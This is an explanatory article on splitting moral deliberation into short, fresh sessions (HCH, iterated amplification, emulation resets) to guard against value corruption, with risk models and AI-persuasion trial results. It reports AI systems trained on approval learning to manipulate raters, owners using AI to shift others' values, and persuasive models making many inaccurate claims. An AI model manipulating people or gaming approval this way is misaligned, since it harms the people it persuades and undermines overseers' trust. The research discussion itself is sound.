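# Short, Bounded Deliberation Sessions as Protection Against the Corruption of Human Values

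## What is the proposal, and what is it meant to protect against?

Short, bounded deliberation divides a question among many people, who each work on a small piece for a brief, fixed period, hand back an answer and stop. Other people, under the same limits, combine the answers. The idea comes from research on training AI systems with human judgment, where some tasks are too big for one person to assess. It could in principle also be used for moral questions, where limiting how long each person deliberates and how much they see would leave less opportunity for manipulation or for a slow drift in their values.

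In 2018, the computer engineer Wei Dai posed a puzzle to a fellow forum member. Someone playing a game on a very powerful computer discovers that the game has accidentally evolved creatures that seem sentient, and must decide whether it is acceptable to shut the game down. Dai added that leaving it on forever isn't a safe default, because if shutting it down would have been fine, the player is wasting resources that could have created more value elsewhere.

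One way to get an answer is to have a thoughtful person spend ten years on the question, reading philosophy of mind, talking to whomever she likes, and changing her view several times before she reports. At forty hours a week, that is about 20,000 hours. The same hours could instead be split into 80,000 fifteen-minute sessions, each with a different deliberator (a person asked to think about a question or a piece of one). One deliberator is asked, "If someone saves a process and never resumes it, has the process ended?" Another is asked, "Two identical copies of a mind are running and someone stops one of them. Has anybody lost anything?" A third sees only the answers to six such questions and judges whether they are consistent. Few of the deliberators know that a game is involved, and no session is long enough for a persuader to talk someone into a new outlook on life.

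The woman with ten years has no such protection. She may end up with values she would once have found repellent, perhaps for good reasons, or perhaps because she was swayed by a charismatic friend or by an AI adviser that had learned which arguments move her.

The 80,000 sessions limit time, what each person sees, and memory, since nobody carries anything from one session into the next. Each limit can be used without the others. A deliberator could have fifteen minutes with the whole file, or a month with one sentence of it. She could also come back every morning, read freely until evening, and forget it all overnight. People cannot forget on demand, so a strict limit on memory means using each person only once, whereas an operator can restart software from the same state as often as needed.

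Each limit should block something different. A short session leaves a persuader little time to build on small concessions. A narrow view separates the parts of an argument that works only as a whole. Starting each session fresh stops small shifts from adding up. The limits may not work this way in practice, and evidence that one works is not evidence that the others do.

### Amplification, distillation and HCH

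Most of the method comes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) addresses the difficulty of training AI systems on tasks where people can't easily judge performance. An AI system learns from a training signal, meaning examples or scores that show how well it is doing. The rules of a board game supply this signal, and a person can supply it for labelling pictures. But nobody can understand enough of a large computer network to judge whether a system is managing its security well, and waiting for the results takes years. Developers can instead use something easy to measure, such as how satisfied users say they are, but a system trained hard on that measure may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

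Their alternative is to let a human expert, H, work with several copies of X, the AI system in training. It runs like this:

1. H receives a question Q and writes a subquestion that would help to answer it.
2. A copy of X answers the subquestion.
3. H reads the answer and writes another subquestion, and so on for a fixed number of rounds.
4. H writes an answer A to the original question.
5. X trains on the pair (Q, A), so that it learns to give A directly, without the subquestions.

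Steps 1 to 4 are amplification, in which H works with many assistants and can answer more than H or X alone. Christiano and colleagues write this combination as $\text{Amplify}^H(X)$. Step 5 is distillation, which trains X, a single fast system, to reproduce what the slow group did. The improved X then supplies the assistants for the next round.

At the start X answers at random, so H can only answer questions that H could answer without help. X learns to copy those easy answers. H can then split slightly harder questions into easy ones for X, X learns the answers to the harder questions, and the process repeats with still harder ones. OpenAI, where Christiano then worked, described the same process, which starts with small tasks and moves to larger ones that people break into pieces the previous system can already solve. If all goes well, the final system behaves like an enormous team of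 copies of H.

The guest post *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, which summarises Christiano's scheme, compares it to AlphaGo Zero, the program that became very strong at Go by training on the results of its own search. Unlike Go, where the rules determine the winner, amplification has no external standard for a good answer, which matters a good deal for moral questions. Christiano and colleagues say the standard is implicit in how the human chooses subquestions and combines the answers, which usually involves value judgments as well as facts. X therefore learns any flaws in H's judgment.

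The experiments did not test any of this on people. They used a hand-coded algorithm in place of H on five artificial tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. X learned the tasks almost as fast as a system trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a problem, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of worked answers. This is a good result about learning, but the paper claims no evidence about whether people can split up the questions they care about.

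HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH", is the ideal version of the same thing, without the AI system. In *Humans Consulting HCH*, an essay first posted online in January 2016, Christiano (2018) imagines a man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh is therefore consulting a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on.

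Readers wondered how this could ever produce an answer, and it doesn't if Hugh just passes his question on. It works only if each copy answers what he can and hands down smaller questions than the one he received. One reader gave the example of a mathematical conjecture. The top Hugh cannot prove it but sees that he could if he had three lemmas (smaller results used in a proof). The copy who gets the first lemma sees that it would follow from three smaller ones, and so on until a Hugh can prove his piece directly. The proofs are then passed back up. If the chain of questions never ends, the definition does not pick out a single process. Another reader imagined a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer, which would also satisfy the definition. Christiano agreed that it would take work to rule such cases out.

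The same reader suggested limiting the tree of Hughs to ten levels, with one day of thought and ten questions for each copy. That makes about 1.1 billion days, or three million years, of thought, none of it in a stretch longer than a day. Christiano guessed that this is roughly what it takes to get from no calculus to general relativity, though he added that most people are less optimistic. The reader replied that one day is too little even to become fluent in calculus, and the exchange ended there. The whole proposal depends on universality, the hope that enough copies of a limited thinker can together carry out arbitrarily sophisticated reasoning.

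HCH's definition fixes only one of the three limits, the fresh start, because every copy begins as the same Hugh. The designer chooses how much time each copy gets, such as an hour or a day. A narrow view is not part of HCH, since the top Hugh reads the entire question. Christiano and colleagues do let the expert look at small parts of a long document as needed, but they do so because the document may be too long for anyone to read. Christiano narrows the view for protection in a stricter variant he called meta-execution, in which no deliberator sees the whole input or the whole chain of reasoning.

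### From AI training to moral reflection

The long reflection is a proposed period in which humanity works out its values before it takes irreversible steps, such as settling other star systems or remaking human nature. The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord did the most to make the idea known. The case for it is that moral views have changed a great deal in a few centuries, today's views probably contain errors too, and some decisions will determine the future permanently, so it would be better to think first. But a long reflection lasts long enough for values to drift, and everyone taking part can influence everyone else. These risks have led to interest in whether a reflection made up of many short sessions could reach the same conclusions with less exposure to them.

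Christiano's posts of 2016 to 2018 concern overseers, the people whose judgments train an AI system. Applying the posts to moral reflection is an inference from his work, not a claim he made. He came closest in the essay on HCH, where he called HCH the best way he knew to specify "a human's enlightened judgment" but added that it had plenty of problems.

Moving from AI training to moral reflection is a substantial step. An AI developer can select overseers, brief them, replace any who go wrong, and often check by other means whether the trained system is useful. Moral reflection is meant to produce the answer itself, and nobody has a known correct answer to check it against. The people doing the thinking are also the people whose values are in question. The participants differ too. HCH consists of copies of one person, Hugh, so its answer is in some sense his, but 80,000 strangers with fifteen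 minutes each would all bring their own values, and it isn't obvious whose view the combined answer would express.

### The dangers

The worry behind the proposal is that human judgment fails in the ways that machine learning fails. A system that learned to recognise road signs from daytime photographs may fail at night because the conditions differ from those of its training, a problem called distributional shift. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for the eye to notice, to make the system get it badly wrong. In 2018 Dai argued that there is no reason to expect human values to be free of similar faults. He had earlier assumed that people have something like software bugs, which cause bad behaviour in rare cases. He now thought it more likely that people behave sensibly only in a small, hard-to-define region of possible situations, with a lot of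 bad behaviour around it.

One of several readers who disagreed with Dai thought that the danger lies in reflection and that gut feeling is the safety check. When a grand theory of society calls for killing a class of people, people feel in their gut that this is wrong. Dai replied with his puzzle about the game. Gut feelings formed in a narrow range of situations, and hardly anyone has a trustworthy one about whether it is all right to delete one of two identical sentient creatures. He granted that reflection often goes wrong too, and came to think of intuition and explicit reasoning as checks on each other. They can still fail together, as in motivated reasoning, and he offered Nazism and cults as possible cases where people had already found other people's weak spots.

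Another researcher pointed out that explicit reasoning has served people well in environments very different from the one it evolved in. Dai partly agreed. He found it plausible that explicit reasoning eventually converges on correct judgments, given enough time and discussion with friendly people, though perhaps only for the few who are especially good at it. This is a difficulty for building moral reflection out of fifteen-minute sessions, because the sessions remove both the time and the discussion.

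Christiano agreed that some inputs make people behave badly, but he doubted that the comparison with machine learning added much, since the remedies available in the two cases are so different.

From this framing Dai drew two problems, which he thought researchers were neglecting.

Human values could be corrupted even if nobody means any harm. AI systems that are trying to help could give people so much power so fast, or put them in such novel situations, that their moral development cannot keep up. They could offer new pleasures that some part of human motivation finds irresistible, like stronger versions of video games and social media. A system that sincerely tries to find out what a person most wants is searching over that person's reactions, and it may find an adversarial example, an option the person enthusiastically approves of for no good reason. A person might also ask for the best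 moral argument on a question and get one that is wrong but extremely persuasive. Dai said that the addictions could arise without AI, and the same is true of the other problems, but AI would probably speed up the production of such things more than the understanding of how to handle them.

The other problem is deliberate manipulation. If many AI systems serve different owners, each owner has an incentive to use them to manipulate other people's values. Dai thought that the attacker has the easier job. An attacker can measure success by checking whether the target has adopted the intended values or started to act in the attacker's interest, and it is easy to train a system on a goal that is easy to measure. A defender has to distinguish manipulation from useful information, and no one has a good measure of that. Cutting off all outside contact would work as a defence, but it would also stunt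 the isolated person's moral development. Dai also thought that people with complex values they are unsure of are at a further disadvantage, because a rival with simple values has less to protect.

Christiano had drawn up his own list of ways human judgment goes wrong, with training in mind. It is more mundane than Dai's and includes trickery, threats, and bugs or badly placed buttons in the interface through which people give their judgments. It also includes stranger failures like the one in Neal Stephenson's novel *Snow Crash*, where seeing a certain image wrecks the viewer's brain. Training makes these failures serious because when developers push a system hard to win a person's approval, it will tend to find whatever inputs produce unreasonable approval. A system that learns to imitate the person will have the same weak spots.

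Christiano's *Universality and security amplification* defines an attack as a sequence of messages, deliberate or accidental, that makes an agent stop cooperating. Asking more people does not protect against such messages. If ten copies of Christiano read the same clever argument for sabotage, they will all become saboteurs, so a vote among them will not help. He therefore looked for security amplification, a way of combining deliberators so that it is harder to find an input that makes the group fail than one that makes an individual fail.

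Around the time of his 2018 posts, Dai told Christiano that perhaps twenty researchers were working full-time on getting AI systems to have the right motives and, as far as he knew, none on value corruption. He put the danger of well-motivated AI corrupting human values above 20 per cent, assuming superhuman AI arrived within about twenty years. Christiano thought work on the problem was about a tenth as valuable as work on motives, partly because he saw the main obstacle as most people not caring much how their values change, which better theory would not alter. He still thought a ratio of ten to one was about right, which, by Dai's count, implied that two researchers should be working on value corruption.

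Seven years later, in 2025, Dai was still trying to get the subject noticed. His post *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can see it well enough that they are unlikely to allow an AI system to be deployed until it is solved. Illegible problems are obscure or commonly overlooked, so a system may be deployed without solving them. Dai argued that making these problems legible matters more than working on any problem directly. His follow-up of November 2025, *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, lists intentional and unintentional manipulation of people by AI, and the possibility that power granted by AI corrupts human values or perhaps reveals "a dismaying true nature". It also lists iterated amplification among the alignment ideas that he thinks have problems. When a reader asked whether anyone outside the circle of the Machine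 Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, had made progress on any of these problems, Dai answered that not a lot came to mind. He said that Christiano had proposed solutions to some of the problems with amplification, but he was not convinced that they work. This is only Dai's impression of how the field has treated his own concerns.

### What makes a change of values a corruption

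A reader of Dai's posts asked how a person's values could be vulnerable to adversarial examples. An image classifier that labels a panda as a gibbon is wrong because the picture shows a panda, but it is unclear what a person's values could be wrong about if they are themselves the standard.

A workable definition of value corruption is a change in someone's values that the person would not endorse if they understood how it came about. Suppose a man who has eaten meat all his life visits a slaughterhouse, is upset, thinks about it for a month and becomes a vegetarian. If someone told him the full story of his conversion, he would still endorse it, because he already knows the story and thinks it a good reason to change. Now suppose that an app had tried forty versions of the slaughterhouse story on him, kept whichever one brought him back to the app and dropped every fact that weakened the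 effect. He might reach the same opinion, but he may well want to reconsider it if he learned how the app had persuaded him. Christiano used a similar test for single arguments, in which a person has evaluated an argument badly if, with a full understanding of how it convinced them, they would not think that it should have.

Value drift is the broader term for gradual change in values, whether or not anyone intends it. It counts as corruption only when it fails the test.

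The definition refers to "the person", though, without saying whether the earlier or later self should judge the change. A sceptical woman of twenty might enter a strict religious order and, after ten years of silence, little sleep and no contact with her old friends, hold obedience to be among the highest goods. Given a complete and accurate account of what isolation and repetition did to her, she says that this was just what a proud young person needed. Given the same account before she entered, she would have refused to join. The later self acquired her standards from the very process she is supposed to judge. Relying on the earlier self avoids that problem, but it would also condemn many conversions that were plainly improvements.

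Dai had a deeper objection to leaving the matter to people's own preferences. Christiano had described the problem as one of values that evolve over time and preferences about how they evolve. Dai replied that mathematicians would find it odd to hear their subject described as a set of beliefs that change together with preferences about how they change, because mathematicians want to believe what is true. If there are moral truths, or at least facts about what a given person should value, someone could endorse every step of a change and still end up badly wrong. The endorsement test does not depend on whether such truths or facts exist. It detects only changes that people would reject, so it would miss a mistake that they endorsed.

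Short sessions are appealing partly because they avoid the need to apply the test. If a deliberator's values have not changed after fifteen minutes, nobody has to decide whether her earlier or later self should judge the change. The same limit would also have prevented the man at the slaughterhouse from spending a month thinking.

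## Why would short sessions and a fresh start reduce drift?

Suppose every hour of thinking about a moral question moves a person's values one small step, at random, to one side or the other. Many of the steps cancel out, so after 10,000 hours her values will typically be about 100 steps from where they began (the square root of 10,000). If the steps all go the same way instead, say because she works with the same persuasive adviser throughout, her values will end up 10,000 steps away. But if 10,000 people each think for one hour, each person's values move only one step, whether the steps are random or all go the same way.

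This protection needs both the time limit and the fresh start. If the same woman comes back every day for another hour with her memory intact, the breaks don't undo any drift. If she forgets everything only once every five years, she has plenty of time to drift in between.

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, described such resets for emulations, meaning software that closely mimics a human brain. An operator could save an emulation's state, make as many copies as the work requires, and replace each copy with a fresh one after a short period, before its ideology has time to drift. Shulman was writing about groups of copies that might staff a police force or enforce a treaty, not about moral reflection. A reset preserves whatever values the saved copy had, and he noted that the groups could uphold either a liberal democratic constitution or a permanent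 totalitarian state.

*AGI and Lock-in*, a report on whether institutions run by AI could keep the same goals for very long periods, attributes changes in human values to aging, social pressure, bodily conditions such as hunger, and learning something new or thinking about a new argument. An hour is too short for aging to change someone's values and usually too short for social pressure to do so. But a person can read a new argument and be convinced by it in five minutes. The report also warns that resets block the changes that come from reflection and learning, and expresses hope that many people would want to keep those changes.

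### How the risk changes over time

How much splitting helps therefore depends on when the danger comes. The following model is this reference's own illustration, and none of the authors discussed here uses it. Let the cumulative risk of corruption after $t$ hours be

$$R(t) = \left(\frac{t}{\tau}\right)^k$$

The probability that a deliberator has become corrupted by then is $1 - e^{-R}$, which is close to $R$ when $R$ is small. The constant $\tau$ is the number of hours at which $R$ reaches 1 and the probability reaches 63 per cent. The exponent $k$ sets how the danger changes over time. Each hour is more dangerous than the one before if $k$ is above 1, equally dangerous if $k$ is 1, and less dangerous if $k$ is below 1.

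Now divide $T$ hours of thought into $T/s$ fresh sessions of $s$ hours each. Every session carries a risk of $(s/\tau)^k$, so the total is

$$\frac{T}{s}\left(\frac{s}{\tau}\right)^k = \left(\frac{T}{\tau}\right)^k\left(\frac{s}{T}\right)^{k-1}$$

The first factor on the right is the risk for one person who thinks for all $T$ hours. Splitting the work multiplies that risk by $(s/T)^{k-1}$. The table gives the total risk when both $T$ and $\tau$ are 10,000 hours, so one person working alone always has a risk of 1. For the short sessions, the total is roughly the expected number of corrupted sessions.

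| $k$ | One person, 10,000 hours | 1,250 sessions of 8 hours | 10,000 sessions of 1 hour | 40,000 sessions of 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.0008 | 0.0001 | 0.000025 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.028 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 35 | 100 | 200 |

With $k = 2$, the risk is one in 100 million in the first hour and about one in 5,000 in the last. This pattern would arise if a persuader needed time to gain someone's trust, get her to agree to something small, and build on that. One-hour sessions repeat only the safer first hour, which reduces the total risk by a factor of 10,000.

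When $k = 1$, splitting deliberation into shorter sessions does not change the expected number of corruptions. The risk at any moment does not depend on how long the session has already lasted, just as the risk of being struck by lightning does not depend on how long someone has already been outside.

With $k = 0.5$, the risk is one in 100 in the first hour and only one in 20,000 in the last. The risk could drop because newcomers have not yet learned to spot a trick that an experienced deliberator would recognise at once, or because people differ. Suppose that one person in 100 would fall for a certain trick within the hour and the other 99 never would. A single deliberator then has a 1 per cent chance of falling for it, however long she works. Splitting the work among 10,000 newcomers makes corruption far more common, because about 100 of them will fall for the trick.

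Each copy of an emulation can start fresh and still be experienced. Shulman suggested testing a saved emulation exhaustively, including in staged situations, before copying it. If a job required learning, the operator could let the emulation learn, save it again, and make the copies from that later state. The copies would avoid beginner's mistakes, but they would all inherit any drift from the learning period. People could likewise be trained before their sessions, but a useful course would take long enough to change their values.

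The real risk may not follow a single value of $k$. It might be high in the first few minutes, fall as the deliberator gets used to the task, and rise again over months if she loses touch with her friends. Persuasion experiments can measure the risk in the first few minutes, but following someone for 10,000 hours would take about five years of full-time work.

### Voting among fresh deliberators

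Short sessions limit the damage from corruption even when they do not reduce how often it occurs. If the risk of corruption is a constant one in 10,000 per hour, one person who thinks for 10,000 hours has a 63 per cent chance of becoming corrupted, and on average she will spend about 3,700 of those hours thinking with corrupted values. If 10,000 people think for an hour each, the chance that at least one of them becomes corrupted is also 63 per cent. But the expected number of corrupted people is one, and each corrupted person spoils only one of the 10,000 answers.

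One bad answer can still ruin the result if everything else depends on it. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a 2018 analysis of Christiano's approach, gives this as a reason against using many overseers. The more copies of an overseer work on a problem, the more likely it is that one becomes corrupted, and the corruption can then spread through what the copies tell each other.

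One remedy is to give each task to three fresh people and go with the majority. The majority is corrupted only if at least two of the three people are. If failures are independent, the probability of this is about $3 \times (1/10{,}000)^2$, or three in 100 million, for each task, and about 3 in 10,000 that it happens at least once over 10,000 tasks. This takes 30,000 hours of work instead of 10,000.

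Suppose the same 30,000 hours were split among three people who each think for 10,000 hours and then vote. Each has a 63 per cent chance of being corrupted by the end, and there is a 69 per cent chance that at least two of them are. The majority is therefore more likely to be corrupted than any one voter, because voting only helps when each voter is more likely to be sound than not. Short sessions let people vote while nearly all of them are still sound.

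Christiano uses "reliability amplification" for the general problem of combining deliberators so that rare, independent failures become rarer. His example of such a failure is a copy of himself who, one day in a million, has an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. Combining deliberators without some protection makes these failures more common. If an answer draws on ten assistants and each has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong, about one answer in ten will involve a failure, and repeating the process adds more.

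A simple majority works for a yes-or-no question, but most moral questions have more than two possible answers. For these, Christiano proposed that three agents talk for a while and each suggest an action. They then vote by approving as many of the three suggestions as they like, and the procedure picks at random among those with the most approvals. If each agent has a probability $\varepsilon$ of being bad, the chance that two are bad is tiny, so the main risk is one bad agent among three, which has a probability of about $3\varepsilon$. If the agents chose a suggestion at random, the bad one would win a third of the time, and the chance of failure would be $\varepsilon$, the same as for a single agent. The procedure helps only if the two good agents can recognise a good suggestion more often than chance.

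Agents with good answers may not be able to agree with each other. Suppose a question has 99 good answers and one bad one, and each agent picks one of the 100 at random. If the agents with good answers can't agree, nobody can tell which answer is bad, and the chance of failure stays at 1 per cent. This would be a serious problem for moral questions, where several thoughtful people could well give different but defensible answers.

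The procedure also requires the three agents to be about equally able, because a bad agent who is much cleverer than the other two may steer their choice towards failures too subtle for them to notice. And the discussion leaves less time to think. If three people have an hour each and spend half of it arguing about their suggestions, each has only half an hour to think about the question.

Christiano worked out what this loss of ability means for the whole scheme. Suppose that one round of splitting up work raises ability by $\Delta'$ but multiplies the chance of failure by $R'$, while one round of voting divides the chance of failure by $R$ but lowers ability by $\Delta$. Undoing the harm from one round of splitting takes $\log R' / \log R$ rounds of voting. If splitting makes failure ten times as likely and voting makes it three times less likely, for example, that is about 2.1 rounds.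 The scheme makes progress only if

$$\frac{\Delta'}{\log R'} > \frac{\Delta}{\log R}$$

or in other words, if splitting gains more ability than the repairs cost. Christiano thought this quite plausible but by no means certain.

### When the failures are not independent

All of these figures assume that deliberators fail independently of one another. *AGI and Lock-in* discusses the same assumption for computers. If a machine stores several copies of its data, random damage is very unlikely to change a majority of them. But a meteor that hits the machine damages every copy inside it at once, so the extra copies don't help.

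A sufficiently persuasive argument can corrupt everyone who reads it, so having several people vote may not protect against it. Suppose that an average of one session in 10,000 ends in corruption. Every deliberator might have a small chance of going wrong, whatever she reads, or one of the 10,000 tasks might contain an argument that convinces everybody who reads it, while the others are harmless. An operator who gives each task to one person would expect one corrupted answer in either case. If three people vote on each task, corrupted answers from random failures almost disappear, but the persuasive argument still corrupts the answer to its task, because all three people have read it. If it convinces only 90 per cent of readers, voting raises the chance of a corrupted answer to that task from 90 to 97 per cent.

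Even a little shared risk makes the earlier figure of 3 in 10,000 much too low. Suppose that 99 per cent of the risk is independent and only 1 per cent comes from arguments that convince everyone. The chance of a corrupted majority somewhere in the 10,000 tasks is then about 1 per cent, more than thirty times as high. An operator could look for shared risk by giving the same tasks to several people and checking whether the failures cluster on particular tasks, but this only works if the operator can recognise a corrupted answer.

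A time limit doesn't stop an argument that works within a single session, and a reset doesn't help because each new deliberator is as unprepared for the argument as the last. Of the three limits, only the narrow view is meant to stop such an argument.

### A billion days of thought

The ten-level tree that a reader who posts as cousin_it proposed in a comment on Christiano's essay, with one day and ten questions for each Hugh, takes splitting much further. There is one Hugh at the top, ten on the next level, a hundred on the one after that, and so on down to a billion on the tenth:

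$$1 + 10 + 10^2 + \dots + 10^9 = 1{,}111{,}111{,}111$$

Nine in ten of these Hughs are on the bottom level and have nobody to ask.

Another reader pointed out that time has to stop for each Hugh while he waits for an answer. The whole tree could finish in about ten days if every Hugh sends his ten questions at once. But if every Hugh waits for each answer before writing his next question, the sessions run one after another for three million years, and a line of thought could in principle run through all 1.1 billion of them.

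What is learned in the lower sessions reaches the top only if it fits into the messages. If the top Hugh spent his whole eight-hour day reading at 250 words a minute, he would get through 120,000 words, the length of a long novel. His ten answers could be 12,000 words each, and they would have to contain everything he learned from the 1.1 billion days below him. He would also have no time left to think about it.

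Christiano guessed that the tree could get from no calculus to general relativity, provided the Hughs could use pointers, which are short references to longer pieces of text. A Hugh can pass a pointer to another copy without reading the text it refers to, so a long proof can move from one part of the tree to another. But pointers don't help when a Hugh has to understand the proof himself, which is why cousin_it's objection about calculus is a strong one. If fluency takes more than a day to acquire, no Hugh ever has it, however good the notes he receives.

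The same difficulty arises when sessions follow one another. Suppose each deliberator has an hour and adds one page of notes, which takes two minutes to read. After thirty sessions, the next person needs the whole hour to read the notes. Somebody has to condense them, and the line of thought then depends on what that person chose to leave out.

A tree of this size also needs more protection than 10,000 tasks do. At one corruption per 10,000 hours and eight hours to a day, about 890,000 of the Hughs would become corrupted. If three Hughs voted at every point in the tree, about 2,100 of the majorities would still be corrupted. With five there would be about six, and with seven the chance of even one would be under 2 per cent. A few more Hughs at each point therefore add a lot of safety. This fits a result about computers that *AGI and Lock-in* reports, where the number of copies needed grows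 only with the logarithm of the number of steps. But the calculation assumes that the Hughs fail independently, and they are all the same man, so an argument that persuades one of them will probably persuade the other six.

### How long is a short session?

Writers who give a session length mostly assume between fifteen minutes and a day, and few explain why. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* gives this range for overseers who may read freely until their time is up. Its concern about the shortest sessions is that the work might not get done. It asks whether a group could solve a problem from a mathematics textbook if nobody in it understood the material and each person had only fifteen minutes with the book.

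In the comments on Christiano's essay, cousin_it chose a day to make a vague question definite. Another reader used an hour as his example and said it was unclear whether any human exists for whom an HCH made of such short sessions would outperform people. Shulman had tasks of under an hour in mind, but mainly for productivity. A saved emulation could start at its most alert, do one short job and be deleted before it got tired. A critic of Christiano's training scheme thought the limit was one day because training needs a great many examples of people's work, and there would never be enough if each took a month.

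In an online discussion about resetting an emulated scientist every hour, one participant asked how anybody could know that an hour was short enough to prevent value drift. Another replied that, in ordinary experience, people with stable and thoughtful personalities rarely change their values much in an hour if their surroundings are stable and nothing too stimulating happens. This is reasonable, but it doesn't cover a scientist who is talking to a skilled persuader, because those surroundings aren't stable.

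The risk model can suggest a length once it includes the time that each new deliberator spends finding out what the question is about. Call this $o$. A session of $s$ hours then contains only $s - o$ hours of useful thought, so very short sessions waste most of their time and the operator needs many more of them. When $k$ is above 1, the total risk is lowest at

$$s = \frac{k}{k-1}\,o$$

If it takes ten minutes to get into a question and $k = 2$, the best session lasts twenty minutes. With $k = 1.1$, it lasts nearly two hours. With $k = 1$ or less, longer sessions are always better, because each new person adds risk while getting into the question. Fifteen-minute sessions make sense only if people can get into a question within a few minutes. If a moral question takes two weeks of reading before someone can say anything useful about it, the best session lasts a month even with $k = 2$.

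## How much can one short conversation change a person?

In recent trials of AI persuasion, a typical conversation lasted between nine and fourteen minutes. The shortest session that writers on deliberation usually have in mind is slightly longer, at fifteen minutes, so the trials give some idea of what a persuader could do in one session.

A persuader can also work more slowly, by moving someone a little in each of many conversations or by building a relationship in which she comes to trust him and expects something from him in return. Short sessions that each start fresh should hinder both methods. They less obviously protect against a persuader who needs only one conversation.

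Few of the trials measure values. Most measure beliefs (what someone thinks is true) or attitudes (how far someone is for or against a particular thing). Values are more general. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) follows the psychologist Shalom Schwartz in treating them as deep guiding principles that apply across many situations.

Suppose a man supports rent control because he wants poor families to be able to stay in their homes. Someone convinces him that rent control makes landlords let fewer flats, and he comes to oppose it. His belief about what the policy does has changed, but his values have not, and they are why his attitude to the policy changed. If the persuader had instead convinced him that it doesn't matter what happens to poor families, his values would have changed. A survey that asked only about rent control would record the same shift in both cases.

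But a changed belief can be enough to spoil a moral answer. If someone convinces a deliberator that the creatures in Dai's game can't feel anything, she may well say it is fine to shut the game down, even though her values haven't changed.

### A single conversation

In 2024 Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in *Science* that conversations with an AI system reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, and they followed up with participants two months later. Since then, larger trials have studied political attitudes.

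Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three randomised experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with a language model instructed to persuade them, and then rated the statement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. In the average condition, people ended up 9.4 points closer to the model's position than a control group did. For the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, the researchers estimated a shift of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained.

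Some participants only read a 200-word message written by the model instead of talking with it. Conversation was more persuasive than the message, by 41 per cent for GPT-4o and 52 per cent for GPT-4.5. But the message alone still moved people by about 7 points, roughly two thirds of the full effect, in the minute or so it takes to read. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of time, because a conversation also lets the model answer objections. Still, it suggests that cutting a session from nine minutes to one would leave most of the influence in place. In the risk model, danger concentrated this early means a $k$ below 1, so shorter sessions would make matters worse. The result for written messages is also more relevant to Christiano's scheme, in which deliberators mostly read answers that others have written.

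The models were most persuasive when they were instructed to supply facts and evidence, which moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, did worse than the plain instruction. These results fit the rent control example, in which new information changes a person's attitude but not their values. But in the most persuasive setups, the researchers' fact-checking rated almost 30 per cent of the models' claims as inaccurate.

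*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared AI systems with skilled people. Its four randomised trials had 6,923 participants, who did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. In the first three trials, each conversation was about one of ten UK policy proposals and typically lasted 14 minutes. The table shows how far each persuader moved people on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

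| Persuader | Preparation | Shift in attitude |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| Professional fundraisers | A week's notice, and typically about 10,000 conversations in their careers | 6.9 |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | About three hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | Eight more hours, with a tool that showed what the AI would have written | 9.7 |
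| AI held to the debaters' speed and message length | | about 10 |
| AI without limits | | about 13 |

Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking with an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking with a person, depending on the group of persuaders. If a session ends in a yes-or-no answer, persuasion on this scale would change many of the answers. A vote wouldn't correct them if all the voters had talked to the same adviser.

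The AI's lead seems to come from how much it writes. It sent messages of about 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. An operator could therefore limit how many words an adviser may send. But the restriction removed only about 30 per cent of the AI's effect, so a deliberator would still face an adviser as effective as a champion debater.

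People were also poor at noticing false claims. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly listeners felt that their partner had lied or made things up.

The fourth trial measured behaviour. After a conversation that typically lasted ten minutes, 2,888 participants chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Talking with the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and talking with a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence. Someone who gives more may have started to care more about children in distant countries, which would be a change in her values. Or she may only have learned what the money pays for, which the AI had instructions to tell her.

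In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again. This time, 2,782 people from the first three trials answered the same questions, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation trial, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision about giving. Values are supposed to be fairly stable, so if the conversations had changed many people's values, more of the effect would probably have lasted.

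This fading helps the deliberator, but it comes too late to help her answer. She answers at the end of the fifteen-minute session, when the adviser's influence on her is strongest. Judging by the 2025 experiments, more than half of that influence might wear off if she waited a month before answering, and she could also look up some of what the adviser told her. Somebody with ten years to answer a question gets such pauses anyway.

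None of these trials measured values directly. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Landes, Francis and Everett as evidence that AI can change a person's moral stance, which is closer to a change in values. But a moral stance can also change because of a new belief about the facts, as it did with rent control.

### Weeks of conversation

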